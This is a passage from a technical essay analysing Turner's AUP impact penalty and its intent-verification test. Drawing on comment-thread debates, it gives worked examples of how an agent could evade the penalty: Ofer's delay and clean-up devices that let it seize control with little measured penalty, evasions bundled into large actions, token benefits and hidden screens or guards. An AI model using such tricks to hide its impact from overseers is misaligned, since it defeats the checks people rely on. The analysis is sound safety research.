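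Some useful offsetting has no such double purpose. Another commenter complained that AUP treats building a nuclear reactor and then adding safety features very differently from adding them first. AUP favours adding the safety features first because the dangerous parts are then never unprotected. The test would pass a cooling system that keeps the reactor running, but it would flag a wall that protects only the neighbours, whether the agent built it before or after the reactor. The wall is a larger version of the mat that protects the paperclip workshop.

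### Harm that arrives after the epoch

An agent can also build a device that delays its impact until the epoch is over. Suppose the paperclip machine produces toxic waste, and the agent spends a step fitting a tank that will start leaking in a hundred and one years. Fitting the tank makes no clips within the epoch, so both versions flag it for the same reason as the return arm. If the machine came with such a tank, or if the quickest way to dispose of the waste happened to fail after a century, there would be no separate step to flag, and the formula would not count the leak because it happens after the epoch ends.

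Delay can defeat other penalties too. A commenter on a different impact measure imagined a penalty that compares the world with what would have happened if the AI had never been switched on. Suppose that, in that case, a similar AI would have been switched on three months later. Each AI could build a device set to go off four months after the first AI's start date and fill the world with machinery under its control. The device would go off on the same day either way, so the penalty would be zero. The device itself might well pass Turner's improvement test, because it would eventually serve the goal. Setting the timer would fail the test if it were a separate action, because an unconstrained optimizer would start at once.

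The agent can delay its impact without a device by doing nothing until the epoch is nearly over, when the AUP penalty covers very little of the future, and then acting. Neither version of the test ever flags ∅, and the late action passes if it adds to the goal before the epoch ends. One of Turner's grid worlds contains a harmless case of this timing. An AUP agent had to reach a goal without running over a dog, and it waited until near the end of its plan to cross the dog's path, because the penalty would otherwise have counted the effect of standing in the way.

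To discourage waiting, Turner considered having designers commit in advance to switching off any agent that stays idle for a long time and then starts to act. AUP's ordinary penalty would then be large for acting late, as it is for anything that makes shutdown more likely. Turner left open how far this reasoning could be trusted. The commitment would be needed because the test allows waiting.

### Ofer's delay device

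Ofer, the commenter who compared the test to a random filter, proposed a more elaborate evasion, in which an agent works out that it can seize control in 100 steps. Ofer assumed that an agent with any of the goals in the penalty, including u_A, would seize control first. Without a device, each step brings the agent one step closer to control than a pause would. This changes every attainable utility, so AUP penalizes each step.

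The agent therefore builds a device and switches it on. The device monitors the agent for the next 100 steps and delays it by one step at the end, unless the agent has already paused. The table compares the agent's actual behavior with the hypothetical case used to calculate the penalty at step 40, in which the agent does nothing for one step and then carries on.

| Step | Agent never pauses | Agent pauses at step 40 |
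|---|---|---|
| 0 | Builds and starts the device | Builds and starts the device |
| 1–39 | Plan steps 1–39 | Plan steps 1–39 |
| 40 | Plan step 40 | Does nothing |
| 41–100 | Plan steps 41–100 | Plan steps 40–99 |
| 101 | The device holds it up | Plan step 100 |
| End of 101 | In control | In control |

The agent gains control at the same moment in both columns, no matter when the pause occurs. Every attainable utility is therefore the same whether the agent continues or pauses, so the penalty for continuing is zero. Turner asked whether the penalty might reappear at step 101. Ofer answered that nothing the agent chooses during that step affects the world, so there is nothing to penalize. Turner agreed that the device would avoid this part of the penalty.

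The case also falls outside Turner's theorem that every useful action draws some penalty. The theorem applies to actions that change how well the agent can achieve its own goal, and no single step does this while the device is running. Turner remarked that each step makes no difference on its own, even though the whole plan makes an enormous one. A commenter on *Towards a New Impact Measure* gave a simpler proof that covers more actions, using a goal that scores 1 if the agent performs the action and 0 if it does nothing. If the penalty includes every computable goal, it includes goals like this one, so the penalty for Ofer's 100 steps is not exactly zero. But such a goal exists for every action, so this leftover penalty would be about as large for harmless work and would not help designers detect a seizure of control.

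### What the test flags

Turner first replied that building the device wastes resources that could go toward the goal. Ofer doubted that this waste would show up in the attainable goal utility, which should be approximately the same after any action that doesn't help the agent seize control. Turner answered that approximate equality is not enough, since the improvement test requires a strict increase, and that the device also delays the plan.

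For example, suppose the epoch has 1,000 steps, numbered from 0, and each step in control adds 0.001 to the goal utility. An agent that starts its plan at once is in control for 900 steps. If it does nothing first, it loses one of those steps. If it builds the device first, it loses two, one to the building and one to the delay.

| Action | Attainable goal utility | If it does nothing instead | Best available | Improvement test | Greedy test |
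|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plan step, no device | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.900 | Pass | Pass |
| Build and start the device | 0.898 | 0.899 | 0.900 | Fail | Fail |
| Any plan step, device running | 0.898 | 0.898 | 0.898 | Fail | Pass |

So Turner was right about the device, provided that gaining control later is worse for the agent's goal. If the timing made no difference, all the figures would be equal. The device would then fail the improvement test because of the tie, but it would pass the greedy test.

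Turner later noticed that the improvement test also flags all 100 steps of the plan. With the device running, continuing is no better for u_A than pausing, so no step is a strict improvement. The agent can't easily avoid this, because the device removes the penalty by making continuing and pausing equally good for every goal, including u_A. The greedy test, however, passes every step of the seizure, because continuing and pausing are both best choices once the device is running. It can therefore prevent the seizure only by stopping the device beforehand.

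The first row of the table shows why the device matters to the agent. Without it, the seizure passes both versions, leaving only the ordinary penalty to deter the agent.

### A device that works 99% of the time

Turner then found a way around the second defence. Suppose the device has a 99% chance, rather than a certainty, of delaying an agent that never pauses. Continuing then gives the agent a 1% chance of gaining control one step earlier. In the numerical example, continuing leaves an attainable goal utility of 0.89801 and pausing leaves 0.898, so each of the 100 steps is a strict improvement and passes both versions of the test.

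The penalty for each step is no longer zero, but it is small. Turner gave the total as

Immediate penalty = (n(1 − p) + p) × s

where n is the number of steps in the plan, p is the probability of a delay, and s is the penalty for one step of progress towards control. The term n(1 − p) covers the plan, and the extra p is the ordinary penalty for building the device, which pushes every goal back by p steps on average. With 100 steps and a probability of 99%, the total is 1.99s, compared with 100s for a seizure without the device.

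A more reliable device brings the total down towards s, the penalty for building it. Turner noted that finer actions can reduce the total further. If S is the penalty for the whole seizure without a device, then s is S/n, and the total becomes (1 − p)S + pS/n. Both terms approach zero as the device becomes more reliable and the steps become smaller, although the agent still ends up in control.

This leaves building the device as the only action the test can flag. Building it leaves an attainable goal utility of 0.89801, compared with 0.899 for doing nothing, so it still fails both versions of the test. But the verdict now depends on this one action out of 101, and it fails the improvement test by only 0.00099.

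### The clean-up device

The delay device had another weakness, unrelated to intent verification. Turner's full penalty makes two comparisons for each action and uses the larger result. The immediate penalty, which Ofer's device defeats, measures attainable utilities straight after the action. The long-term penalty measures them after the agent has waited out the rest of the epoch. For step 40 of the plan, it compares an agent that stops for good after 40 steps with one that stops for good after 39. Both agents pause, so the device does nothing in either case, and the agent that took 40 steps is still one step closer to control.

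Ofer's answer was a second device. If the agent stops acting for the rest of the epoch, the device undoes everything the agent has done since building it. Stopping after 40 steps and stopping after 39 then lead to much the same world, and the long-term penalty covers only what the device could not undo. The penalty is calculated from futures in which the agent stops and the device cleans up, but in reality the agent keeps acting until it has control, so the clean-up never happens.

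Turner objected that cleaning up is itself an impact, because making a paperclip and then destroying it uses more energy than only making it. Ofer replied that the device could offset this by saving resources that people would otherwise waste before the end of the epoch. Turner also argued that a machine able to reverse a bid for control would be useful for almost any goal, so AUP should penalize the agent heavily for building it. Ofer suggested that the machine could destroy itself if anyone tried to use it for another purpose, even during construction. Turner did not see how a half-built machine could already contain the full rules for its own use. Ofer thought the agent might only need to copy itself and give the copy a different goal.

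They also disagreed about how large a penalty the construction work would incur. Turner argued that each step spent on the device sets every other goal back by a step, which is a large penalty when the impact unit is making one paperclip. Ofer asked why a step spent on the device should be more wasteful for other goals than a step of ordinary work, such as a robot moving its arm one centimetre. Neither offered a model that would settle what an agent could build or how large a penalty it would incur. In another comment on *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner tentatively announced a new form of the long-term penalty that would not depend on how behaviour is divided into actions. That addresses a flaw in how the penalty adds up over small steps, which is separate from the trick of undoing them.

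The improvement test rules out the clean-up device more clearly. An unconstrained optimizer in the process of seizing control would never stop permanently, so it would never trigger the clean-up. In the numerical example, a step spent on the device leaves 0.899, the same as doing nothing, and a tie does not pass the test. The step also fails the greedy test, because starting the plan would leave 0.900. Turner called the device "very obvious offsetting".

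If the device is a copy of the agent, as Ofer suggested, the steps that create it could pass the test, because a capable assistant would also help an unconstrained optimizer. The steps that restrict the copy to cleaning up would still fail if they were separate actions. Ofer also pointed out that the test applies only to the agent's own actions, so it doesn't constrain what the device does once it exists.

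### Waste as the telltale

The return arm, the leaking tank and both of Ofer's devices fail because each requires a separate step that improves only the measured penalty. The improvement test always flags such a step. Its formula doesn't include the penalty, so a step that affects nothing else can't make the goal more attainable than doing nothing would. The greedy test also flags the step if the agent had something better to do with the time.

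Turner conjectured that all the known evasions contain such a step, and he relied on intent verification because he thought it the most likely way to prove that they would all fail. He left open whether a plan that an ordinary maximizer would choose anyway might also happen to avoid the penalty, though he thought it unlikely. The factory that already has a vase-returning machine and the waste tank that comes with the paperclip machine are small examples of such plans. Neither is dangerous in itself, but they show that the formula doesn't rule such plans out. Ofer suspected that an agent searching hard enough would find plans with large gains and small penalties.

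Rohin Shah, another commenter, objected to Turner's general way of defending AUP. Turner often answered a worrying case by showing that some other part of the design would catch it. Shah wanted an argument that covered all possible cases, and said that a failure to think of a counterexample was unlikely to change his mind because he had usually looked for one himself already. The devices in these threads give some support to his caution. Turner had found two reasons why an agent would reject Ofer's plan, and the 99% version removed one of them soon after he found it. The remaining reason is that starting the device lowers the agent's score on its goal by 0.00099, and an agent could offset that loss by starting the device in the same action as something slightly more useful.

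## How the size of an action changes the verdict

Whether an agent can hide a device inside a useful action depends on its action granularity, meaning how finely its designers divide its behaviour into separate actions. In Turner's model, an action is whatever the agent chooses between one observation and the next, which could be a small motor movement or an afternoon of errands. The test gives one verdict per action, so it can't accept the useful part of an action and reject the rest.

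Turner wanted plans divided into small actions, and in *Towards a New Impact Measure* he expects an honest plan to pass however small those actions are. Several readers objected that small actions make useful work look like evasion.

### Evasion inside a large action

If an agent told to "go to the store and buy food" also mails parts for an evasion device on the way, the whole trip still passes the improvement test because the agent brings home food.

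The same thing can happen to the earlier paperclip agent if its designers let it choose only once every five steps. That agent has ten steps and can make a clip worth 0.1 in each.

| Five-step action | Attainable goal utility | Improvement test | Greedy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make five clips | 1.0 | Pass | Pass |
| Build the device, then make four clips | 0.9 | Pass | Fail |
| Do nothing | 0.5 | Always allowed | Always allowed |

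Every action in Turner's model, including ∅, takes one time step, so making actions longer also makes the pauses longer. The action that includes building the device easily beats five idle steps. If the agent chose at every step, building the device would leave 0.9, the same as one idle step, and would fail.

The greedy test detects the device at either size. But Turner told one commenter that it was still an open question how to apply intent verification acceptably to large actions.

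Another commenter later argued that because AUP is unsafe when actions are large enough, any argument for its safety that doesn't mention the size of actions must contain a mistake. Turner replied that he had not claimed AUP was safe for very advanced AI. He expected the measured impact to approach a limit as actions became smaller, and thought that people's ordinary idea of an action was probably fine-grained enough. Even if he is right about the penalty, the test could still go wrong, because it depends on whether an action is better than doing nothing, and the answer can change when the action is split in two.

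### Honest restraint in small pieces

Armstrong thought that if actions were small, the test would flag honest agents too. He argued that any action that falls short of the best for u_A combines a part that raises goal utility with a part that lowers it. A robot that carries coffee around a baby is fetching the coffee, but it is also giving up some speed to avoid the baby. If the designers divide the walk into small enough actions, the detour becomes an action of its own, which an unconstrained optimizer would skip. Armstrong concluded that every restrained policy contains such steps, so the test can't distinguish restraint from evasion.

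Part of this follows from the formula for attainable goal utility. At each step, an action may leave less than the best available action would have left. Over the whole epoch, these losses add up to the gap between the best possible result and the result the policy can expect:

Best expected u_A − expected u_A of the policy = expected sum over all steps of [max_b Q_epoch(b) − Q_epoch(a)]

No term in the sum can be negative, so a policy that falls short of the best result must include at least one action that falls short, whatever the size of its actions.

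But that action may be ∅, which both versions of the test allow. An agent that makes four clips and then stops gives up 0.6 in total, losing nothing on the clips and 0.1 on each of six idle steps. An agent that builds the evasion device and then makes nine clips loses 0.1 on building the device, and that action fails because it isn't ∅. A restrained agent therefore passes the test if it can hold back entirely by doing nothing.

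Turner replied that restraint can also pass the improvement test if a gentle step still beats doing nothing. If the step is split into smaller actions, whether they all pass depends on what the agent does in each one. Suppose a gentle step makes half a clip because the machine runs at half speed. Halfway through the step, the agent has made a quarter of a clip and can still reach 0.975, compared with 0.95 if it had been idle. Every smaller piece of the step also passes, so Turner's reply holds. If the agent instead runs the machine at full speed for half the step and sweeps up metal filings for the other half, the step as a whole still passes. But the sweeping makes no clips, so as a separate action it ties with doing nothing and fails, contrary to Turner's reply.

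Armstrong's own example was a paperclip machine that asks for confirmation. The agent orders one clip, the machine asks whether it is sure it doesn't want any more, and the agent answers "Y". Armstrong contrasted this with a machine that asks whether the agent is sure it doesn't want to be wireheaded to avoid the penalty, and the agent again answers "Y". Taken literally, both answers decline the offer. Declining more clips lowers goal utility, but declining the wireheading does not. Armstrong admitted that the examples were a bit silly and offered to work out with Turner how they differ.

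The verdict on the first answer depends on what the machine does if the agent stays silent. Suppose the machine accepts a single order of up to ten clips, there is plenty of time, and the agent can still raise its order by answering "N". Answering "Y" leaves an attainable goal utility of 0.1.

| If the agent doesn't answer, the machine | Silence leaves | Improvement test on "Y" | Greedy test on "Y" | Can the agent get its one clip? |
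|---|---|---|---|---|
| keeps waiting | 1.0 | Fail | Fail | No |
| cancels the order for good | 0 | Pass | Fail | Only under the improvement test |
| makes the one clip | 0.1 | Fail | Fail | Yes, by staying silent |

An agent facing the first machine can't confirm its modest order, because staying silent keeps the larger order available. The third machine causes no difficulty, because holding back requires no action.

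With the machine that cancels unanswered orders, the improvement test allows the agent to confirm one clip, but it also allows the agent to accept wireheading. Suppose the agent has ordered ten clips and the second question appears. If fitting the wireheading device means losing one clip, accepting it leaves 0.9, while silence leaves 0. Accepting therefore passes the improvement test, but it fails the greedy test because declining would leave 1.0. If fitting the device meant losing no clips, accepting it would pass both tests.

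Armstrong also gave a less contrived case, in which an agent budgets only enough energy for the machine to make one clip. If the machine starts with no energy, supplying enough for one clip is better than doing nothing, and withholding the rest requires no action. If the machine starts with a full supply, the agent has to remove some, which lowers the attainable goal utility. The test flags only the agent that removes energy, although both machines end up with the same amount.

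So Armstrong's claim about *any* restrained policy is too strong. His argument works when an agent must act to hold back, such as by answering a prompt, turning down a supply or clearing up. Armstrong and Turner agreed to continue the discussion on a call, and the thread contains no resolution.

### Work that pays only when it is finished

Ofer objects that the test flags preparation that an unconstrained optimizer would abandon. This objection applies even to an agent that isn't holding back, because most useful tasks take several steps and the early steps achieve nothing by themselves.

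Ofer first said that each action must help the goal even if some unrelated goal then "hijacked" the agent. Turner corrected him, saying that the agent that takes over still has the goal u_A and that making a paperclip now leads to more paperclips by the end of the epoch. Ofer answered that this helps only at the step that completes a clip. If a clip takes five actions, the test won't allow the first one when a maximizer of u_A would then seek power and leave the clip unfinished.

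Suppose an agent has ten steps and each clip is worth 0.1. It can make a clip by hand in five steps. It can also seize a factory in three steps and then make one clip there per step.

If the agent begins a handmade clip, nine steps remain. An optimizer would then drop the clip, spend three steps on the factory and make six clips, for a goal utility of 0.6. If the agent does nothing, nine steps also remain and the goal utility is the same. Beginning the clip is no better than doing nothing, so it fails. The table shows what would happen if the agent could continue.

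| Step of the handmade clip | Attainable if it works | Attainable if it does nothing | Improvement test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.6 | Fail |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | Fail |
| Third | 0.4 | 0.4 | Fail |
| Fourth | 0.3 | 0.3 | Fail |
| Fifth | 0.3 | 0.2 | Pass |

Only the last step passes, and the agent can't reach it. Starting later doesn't help, because with five steps left, beginning a clip and doing nothing both leave 0.1. Doing nothing leaves that much because four steps are enough to seize the factory and make one clip there. The greedy test also flags the handmade clip, since beginning the seizure would leave 0.7. If the ordinary impact penalty rules out the seizure, the agent makes nothing.

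The result depends on how quickly the agent could seize the factory. If seizing it took eight steps, beginning a handmade clip would leave 0.2, because the agent could finish two clips in the ten steps, while doing nothing would leave only 0.1. The agent could then make both clips by hand, and every step would pass. Ofer's objection is therefore most serious for agents that could gain power quickly, which are also those that most need a safeguard.

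If making the clip is a single five-step action, it passes, but the agent could also choose a five-step action in which it builds an evasion device, seizes the factory and makes one clip there. Making the clip passes because it leaves 0.3, from the finished clip plus two from the factory in the last five steps, while idling for five steps leaves 0.2.

| Behaviour | In single steps, either version | As one action, improvement test | As one action, greedy test |
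|---|---|---|---|
| Make a clip by hand | Fail at the first step | Pass (0.3 against 0.2) | Fail (0.3 against 0.7) |
| Build the device, seize the factory, make one clip | Fail at the first step | Pass (0.6 against 0.2) | Fail (0.6 against 0.7) |

None of these arrangements allows the handmade clip while blocking the device. Using small actions blocks both, as does applying the greedy test to large actions. Applying the improvement test to large actions allows both.

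To choose the boundaries by hand, so that "make a clip" counts as one action and the device always counts as a separate one, designers would have to know in advance which stretches of behaviour are useful tasks and which are evasions. The test was meant to distinguish them using the goal and the model of the world.

### Waiting for the last moment

A task also fails the improvement test while the agent could do it equally well later. Suppose an agent has ten steps, needs four of them to paint a wall, and gets a goal utility of 1 if the wall is painted by the end. During the first six steps, the agent can still reach a utility of 1 whether it starts painting or does nothing. At the seventh step, it can reach 1 only by starting, and waiting another step would leave it with 0. The agent may therefore start only at the seventh step, the last one at which it can start and still finish.

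Turner considered the wait harmless if the agent really could finish later. He added that if the agent was wrong about that, it would start when it realized its mistake.

That reply assumes the agent will discover the mistake in time. Suppose the painting agent is certain that its brush works, and finds out at the seventh step that cleaning it takes one more step. It can no longer finish in time, though it would have finished with several steps to spare if it had started at once. Even slight doubt about the brush would have made it start immediately, but a threshold for the minimum benefit of an action could make it wait again.

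Waiting also pushes an honest agent's work towards the end of the epoch, when the AUP penalty captures the least long-term impact. If the epoch lasts a hundred years, the designers might wait a very long time for the agent to paint a wall.

Turner's idea of switching off agents that act after a long idle spell would shorten the wait, but the agent would still idle for as long as the rule allowed. Suppose people will switch off an agent that acts after five idle steps. By the fifth step, the agent would lose its chance to paint if it paused again, so starting is a strict improvement and passes.

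### Smaller actions, larger penalties

Splitting the same plan into smaller actions also never lowers the AUP penalty and can raise it. Suppose an agent fetches pliers and then puts them back. Fetching them raises the attainable utility of some other goal by 0.03, and returning them lowers it by 0.03. The errand adds nothing to the penalty for that goal if it counts as one action, because the net change is zero, but it adds 0.06 before weighting if it counts as two.

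Turner proved the general result with the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. In simplified form, for any goal u,

|Q_u(after both) − Q_u(before)| ≤ |Q_u(after both) − Q_u(after the first)| + |Q_u(after the first) − Q_u(before)|

Splitting an action into two parts leaves the total penalty unchanged when both parts change the attainable utility in the same direction. Otherwise, splitting it increases the total penalty. The impact unit doesn't increase to offset this, because the reference action is still a single action.

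Turner raised this point to answer the worry that most ways of dividing behaviour into actions would make the penalty too lenient. If a coarse division gives a suitable penalty, a finer one is at least as strict. But a finer division also makes the agent's other safeguard, the improvement test, stricter. An agent with very small actions faces larger penalties on its useful plans, and those plans have more steps that could fail the test.

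Turner's rule against actions that increase the impact unit adds to the problem. Shah expected it to rule out about half of all actions, which would seriously hamper an agent with only a few fine-grained actions. Turner called this a great point. If each step of a plan independently had a 50% chance of breaking the rule, only one in 1,024 ten-step plans would be allowed.

Finer actions increase the penalty for existing plans, but they also make new plans possible, and some of those can incur a lower penalty, as with Ofer's delay device. Turner's result compares the same behaviour under two divisions, so it doesn't cover behaviour that only the finer division allows.

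Some people suggested that the penalty shouldn't depend on the size of actions. Turner found the idea intuitive but asked whether it was necessary, given intent verification and a penalty that only grows when actions are divided more finely. One way to get closer to this would be to carry out the whole plan and penalize only the overall difference it makes. Turner objected that this isn't dynamically consistent, meaning the agent could judge the same plan differently after carrying out part of it. It would also bring back offsetting after the fact, because a robot that rescued a vase and then put it back on the belt would make almost no overall difference.

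### Whether the test can be loosened

Turner's preference for a test that is too strict over one that is too lax makes practical sense. A false alarm usually means that a task goes undone, and the designers can see that the agent is idle. A missed evasion may do far more harm, and the designers may not see it at all, because the purpose of evasion is to make a large impact look small.

Turner expected designers to loosen an overly strict test afterwards, much as they would raise the impact budget N. In 2020 he wrote that loosening an impact penalty this way is safe when catastrophic plans draw a penalty several times (for example, ten times) larger than the most impactful plan the designers want. They can then weaken the penalty gradually and stop once the agent is reasonably helpful, before a catastrophic plan becomes worthwhile.

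Ofer applied the same requirement to intent verification by comparing it with a filter that accepts actions at random. Loosening a filter helps only if it admits good actions before bad ones. Turner took the comparison as a caricature of his position and said that ofer was treating false alarms as proof that the underlying idea was wrong. Ofer apologized for the misunderstanding and explained that the random filter was only meant to show what the argument lacked. Turner still had to show that the test could exclude the tricks while allowing good actions, and not just at the few steps where an action brings a large gain.

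Two of the paperclip examples show how much this ordering matters. When the agent makes one clip per step, a greedy test with a margin between 0.05 and 0.1 allows half-speed work but still blocks the device, so the test can be loosened somewhat.

In the factory example, the ordering is useless. The first step of the seizure beats doing nothing by 0.1. Starting a handmade clip and starting an evasion device both tie with doing nothing, because each wastes exactly one step of the optimizer's time, as waving an arm would. If the designers allowed ties to permit the clip, they would also permit the device. If the clip used up wire that the factory needs, it would score below the device, and the designers would have to permit the device before they could permit the clip.

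Another commenter, who supported ofer's argument, granted that people know more about AUP than about an arbitrary filter, but said it wasn't obvious that AUP could be made lenient enough for useful work without also allowing bad behaviour. Turner replied that an AUP agent could seemingly do every task in at least one way, and that designers should expand the number of ways. The factory example is a counterexample to Turner's first claim if the agent has only the two methods described. An agent in a richer world might have other methods, but Turner did not prove that one of them would always pass.

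Shah made a related point with a penalty of 1.01 on every action except ∅. This penalty is easy to state and blocks every evasion, but it is a bad impact penalty because the agent can't do anything. He suspected that no impact measure could be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophic plan and still let an AI do useful things, though he said he hadn't proved it. Turner thought such beliefs had held back earlier work on impact measures and urged caution about claims that cover every possible design. His caution is reasonable, but it gives no particular reason to think that intent verification can be loosened successfully. Turner even asks, as an open question in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, whether the test should be tighter, with more overlap between what the penalized agent and the unconstrained optimizer would prefer.

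Turner suggests following the optimal plan until its impact becomes too large, but this works only when the plan starts with something useful. The agent that makes a clip per step can make four and stop. In the factory example, the agent spends the first three steps of the optimal plan seizing control and makes its first clip at the fourth, so it makes no clips if it stops before it has control.

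Turner's idea was to repeat the harmless opening of a plan in which an optimizer begins by pleasing people and actually doing what they ask. Ofer doubted that anyone could implement this usefully. The designers would have to recognize where the favourable part ends. Each repetition would also change the agent's situation, because people who had received good work would trust it more, and the optimizer might then need less time to please them before moving on to the rest of its plan.

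## Tiny benefits and redescribed actions

An agent might get an evasion device past the improvement test by making the device slightly useful for the agent's goal. A commenter raised this objection in a 2018 discussion of what an impact measure should achieve, and added that the same action can look like waste or progress depending on how someone describes it. The commenter was thinking of a device that is itself an agent, but both objections also apply to simpler devices.

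### A benefit of one thousandth

The earlier paperclip agent, whose clips are worth 0.1 each, could still attain a goal utility of 0.9 after building the evasion device, the same as after doing nothing. Now suppose the device has a scoop that gathers enough scrap wire for a hundredth of a clip. The agent can then attain 0.901 after building it, which is more than after doing nothing.

| Policy | Goal utility | Measured penalty | Extra penalty for failing the improvement test | Score |
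|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint: make four clips, then stop | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Evasion with the plain device | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.01 | −0.21 |
| Evasion with the scoop | 0.901 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.801 |

The scoop adds 0.001 to the goal utility and 1.011 to the score, and evasion becomes the best policy again.

Ofer's delay device needs only a little more to pass the improvement test. If the agent starts the 99% version in the same action as a small job worth 0.001, that action leaves a value of 0.89901, compared with 0.899 for doing nothing, so every action in the seizure passes.

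Benefits this small are easy to find. A one-in-a-hundred chance of saving a single clip is also worth 0.001. Turner expected most actions to change the chance of shutdown at least slightly, because the agent's model is uncertain. An agent has to stay switched on to work, so these changes would also affect its attainable goal utility. Outside simplified examples, few actions would then have exactly the same utility as doing nothing, and a pointless gesture might pass the check because of a tiny difference.

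### Waste or progress

Turner's first answer was to divide the work into smaller actions. Some of these would only stop the device from helping too much, and an agent that cared only about its goal would consider them wasted effort. This does expose the scoop. Fitting the scoop becomes a separate action from building the rest of the device, and it fails the test because it doesn't help the agent reach its goal.

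But the commenter's objection was about cases where the evasion itself produces the benefit. Suppose the agent puts up a screen that hides the damage to the workshop and also keeps dust off the wire, which saves a hundredth of a clip. The same screen does both, so there is no useless part to separate out.

The commenter also rejected the description of such work as waste, arguing that Turner's "don't help me too much" could equally be described as "do this one slightly helpful thing", which is better than doing nothing. The commenter saw no essential difference between the two descriptions that intent verification could detect.

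Taken literally, this is not a problem for the formula, which gives each action a number regardless of how it is described. The commenter was discussing the purpose of intent verification, not Turner's particular formulas. But the two descriptions correspond to different comparisons. An action that leaves 0.901 is 0.001 better than doing nothing and 0.099 worse than making a clip. It counts as progress under the improvement test, which compares it with doing nothing, and as waste under the greedy test, which compares it with making a clip.

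The improvement test can also give different results for the same action, depending on what would happen if the agent did nothing. Suppose a machine has one setting that makes a clip per step and another that puts up the screen and makes a hundredth of a clip. The agent wants to use the screening setting for the first step and then make clips.

| Machine at the start | Doing nothing leaves | Screening setting leaves | Improvement test | Greedy test |
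|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already making clips | 1.0 | 0.901 | Fail | Fail |
| Switched off | 0.9 | 0.901 | Pass | Fail |

Choosing the screening setting reduces the machine's help if it is already making clips, but adds a little help if it is off. If the machine is running, the agent can't avoid this by switching it off first, since that would leave 0.9 against 1.0 and fail the test. But if the machine stops by itself when nobody refills it, the agent can wait for it to stop, because neither version of the test flags doing nothing.

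The greedy test gives the same result in both cases because making clips from the first step would leave 1.0 in each. The commenter's second objection therefore applies mainly to the improvement test.

### Turner's reply

Turner acknowledged that it was an open question whether the wasteful small actions he had in mind always exist. He still saw no reason why some version of intent verification couldn't deal with the problem. He wrote that an agent's tricks might help its goal slightly, but probably less than the most helpful action would.

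This reply moves from the improvement test towards the greedy test, because it compares the screen with making a clip instead of with doing nothing. A greedy test with a margin between 0.05 and 0.099 would flag the screen and still allow the gentler method of making half a clip per step. However, the agent designs the device and can make it more useful. If the screen saved half a clip's worth of wire, it would be exactly as far from the best action as the gentler method, so any margin that allowed one would allow the other.

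Turner's reply also assumes that a more helpful action exists. The commenter pointed out that the problem gets worse once the agent has no other way to improve the outcome. Suppose the agent has made all ten clips and put them in a tray, and there is a 0.2% chance that someone will throw them away before the epoch ends. If the agent does nothing, its attainable goal utility is 0.998. A hidden guard would halve the risk and raise this to 0.999, but a visible guard wouldn't help because people would remove it. If the agent has no better way to protect the clips, installing the hidden guard is the best available action, so it passes both versions of the test.

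The agent gains only 0.001 from the guard, so it will install the guard only if the scaled penalty is less than 0.001. But a guard that hides itself well might have a very small measured penalty and a much larger real effect.

Agents with the goals that people consider safest may often run out of useful things to do. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted goals with an upper bound that an agent can get close to fairly easily. An agent with such a goal soon has only small improvements left to make, and the best of them may be one that evades the penalty.

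The commenter suggested keeping the agent busy after it finishes its task, so that it doesn't build a device merely because it can. Its lower-priority goal might be a routine calculation, such as computing hashes. But if that goal only breaks ties, it can't outweigh a guard that adds 0.001 to the main goal. Designers could make an hour of hashing worth more than the guard, but an unconstrained optimizer would then try to get as many computers as possible for hashing.

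### A minimum benefit

An obvious repair is to require a minimum benefit, δ, so that an action passes only if

Q_epoch(a) ≥ Q_epoch(∅) + δ

With δ set to 0.01, the paperclip agent can no longer put up the screen, but the rule has other effects too.

| Action | Gain over doing nothing | Improvement test | Minimum benefit of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put up the screen | 0.001 | Pass | Fail |
| Make a clip in one action | 0.1 | Pass | Pass |
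| One of twenty smaller actions that together make a clip | 0.005 | Pass | Fail |
| Make a clip and put up the screen in one action | 0.1 | Pass | Pass |

The rule blocks honest work done in small pieces and allows evasion combined with enough useful work. Lowering δ to 0.005 would permit the small pieces, but the agent would then need only a twentieth of a clip's worth of useful work for the rule to allow the evasion.

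A minimum benefit helps against the delay device even if the agent starts it. A device that works with probability p reduces the benefit of each step towards control from 0.001 to (1 − p) × 0.001, which is 0.00001 for the 99% device. If the minimum δ is 0.0005, every step falls below it.

To pass, the agent would have to use a device that works no more than half the time. Turner's formula then gives a total immediate penalty of 50.5s, where s is the penalty for one step towards control, compared with 1.99s for the 99% device and 100s for no device. The rule therefore makes the agent incur about half the penalty it was trying to avoid. The rule works because the delay device hides impact by making each step count less towards both the goal and the penalty. A minimum benefit gives no such protection against the screen, which hides impact without making the clips any less useful.

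Designers could scale the minimum to the length of each action, so that if they require 0.01 for a full step, they require 0.0005 for a twentieth of a step. Each small piece of honest work is worth 0.005 and passes. If putting up the screen takes a full step and its benefit is spread evenly, each twentieth is worth 0.00005 and fails. If the whole benefit comes from one twentieth, that piece passes but the other nineteen fail. The scaled rule also catches an agent that makes a clip and then puts up the screen, because it applies to each stage separately.

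But an agent with two arms could make the clip with one while putting up the screen with the other. Every piece of time would then contain some useful work, however finely designers divide it. Preparation that is useful only when the agent finishes the job still fails this rule, as it does the improvement test.

### Fixing what counts as one action

Designers could fix the length of an action in advance, for example by testing the commands to a robot's motors every tenth of a second. This stops the agent from calling a whole afternoon of work one action, but the agent could still choose movements that combine work with evasion, or start a machine that does the rest.

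Designers could also fix how an action is divided into parts, such as one part for each arm. They could then test each arm's movement by comparing the whole action with the same action performed while that arm stays still. If the first arm makes clips and the second puts up the screen, keeping the second arm still loses only the screen's tiny benefit, so that arm's movement fails the adjusted minimum. Carrying a heavy box with both arms passes because the box would fall if either arm let go.

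This method makes mistakes when the parts can replace each other. If both arms press a switch that needs only one, the switch would still be pressed without moving one arm, so both movements fail the test even though the agent needs one of them. Software also lacks obvious parts like arms. An agent that acts by running programs can start almost anything with one command, and designers would have to decide how to divide the program.

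Dividing the action into times and parts cannot separate the screen's two effects, because the agent produces both with the same movement. Designers would have to compare the screen with another way of keeping off dust, such as a transparent cover. If the cover were available and worked slightly better, the exact greedy test would flag the screen. If it worked equally well, both would pass, and the agent would choose the screen for its smaller penalty.

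### Tax law's version of the test

Courts have long faced a similar question when deciding whether a transaction is tax avoidance. They often ask whether anyone would make the transaction if there were no tax to save. The tax corresponds to the impact penalty, and a business that ignores taxes corresponds to the unconstrained optimizer.

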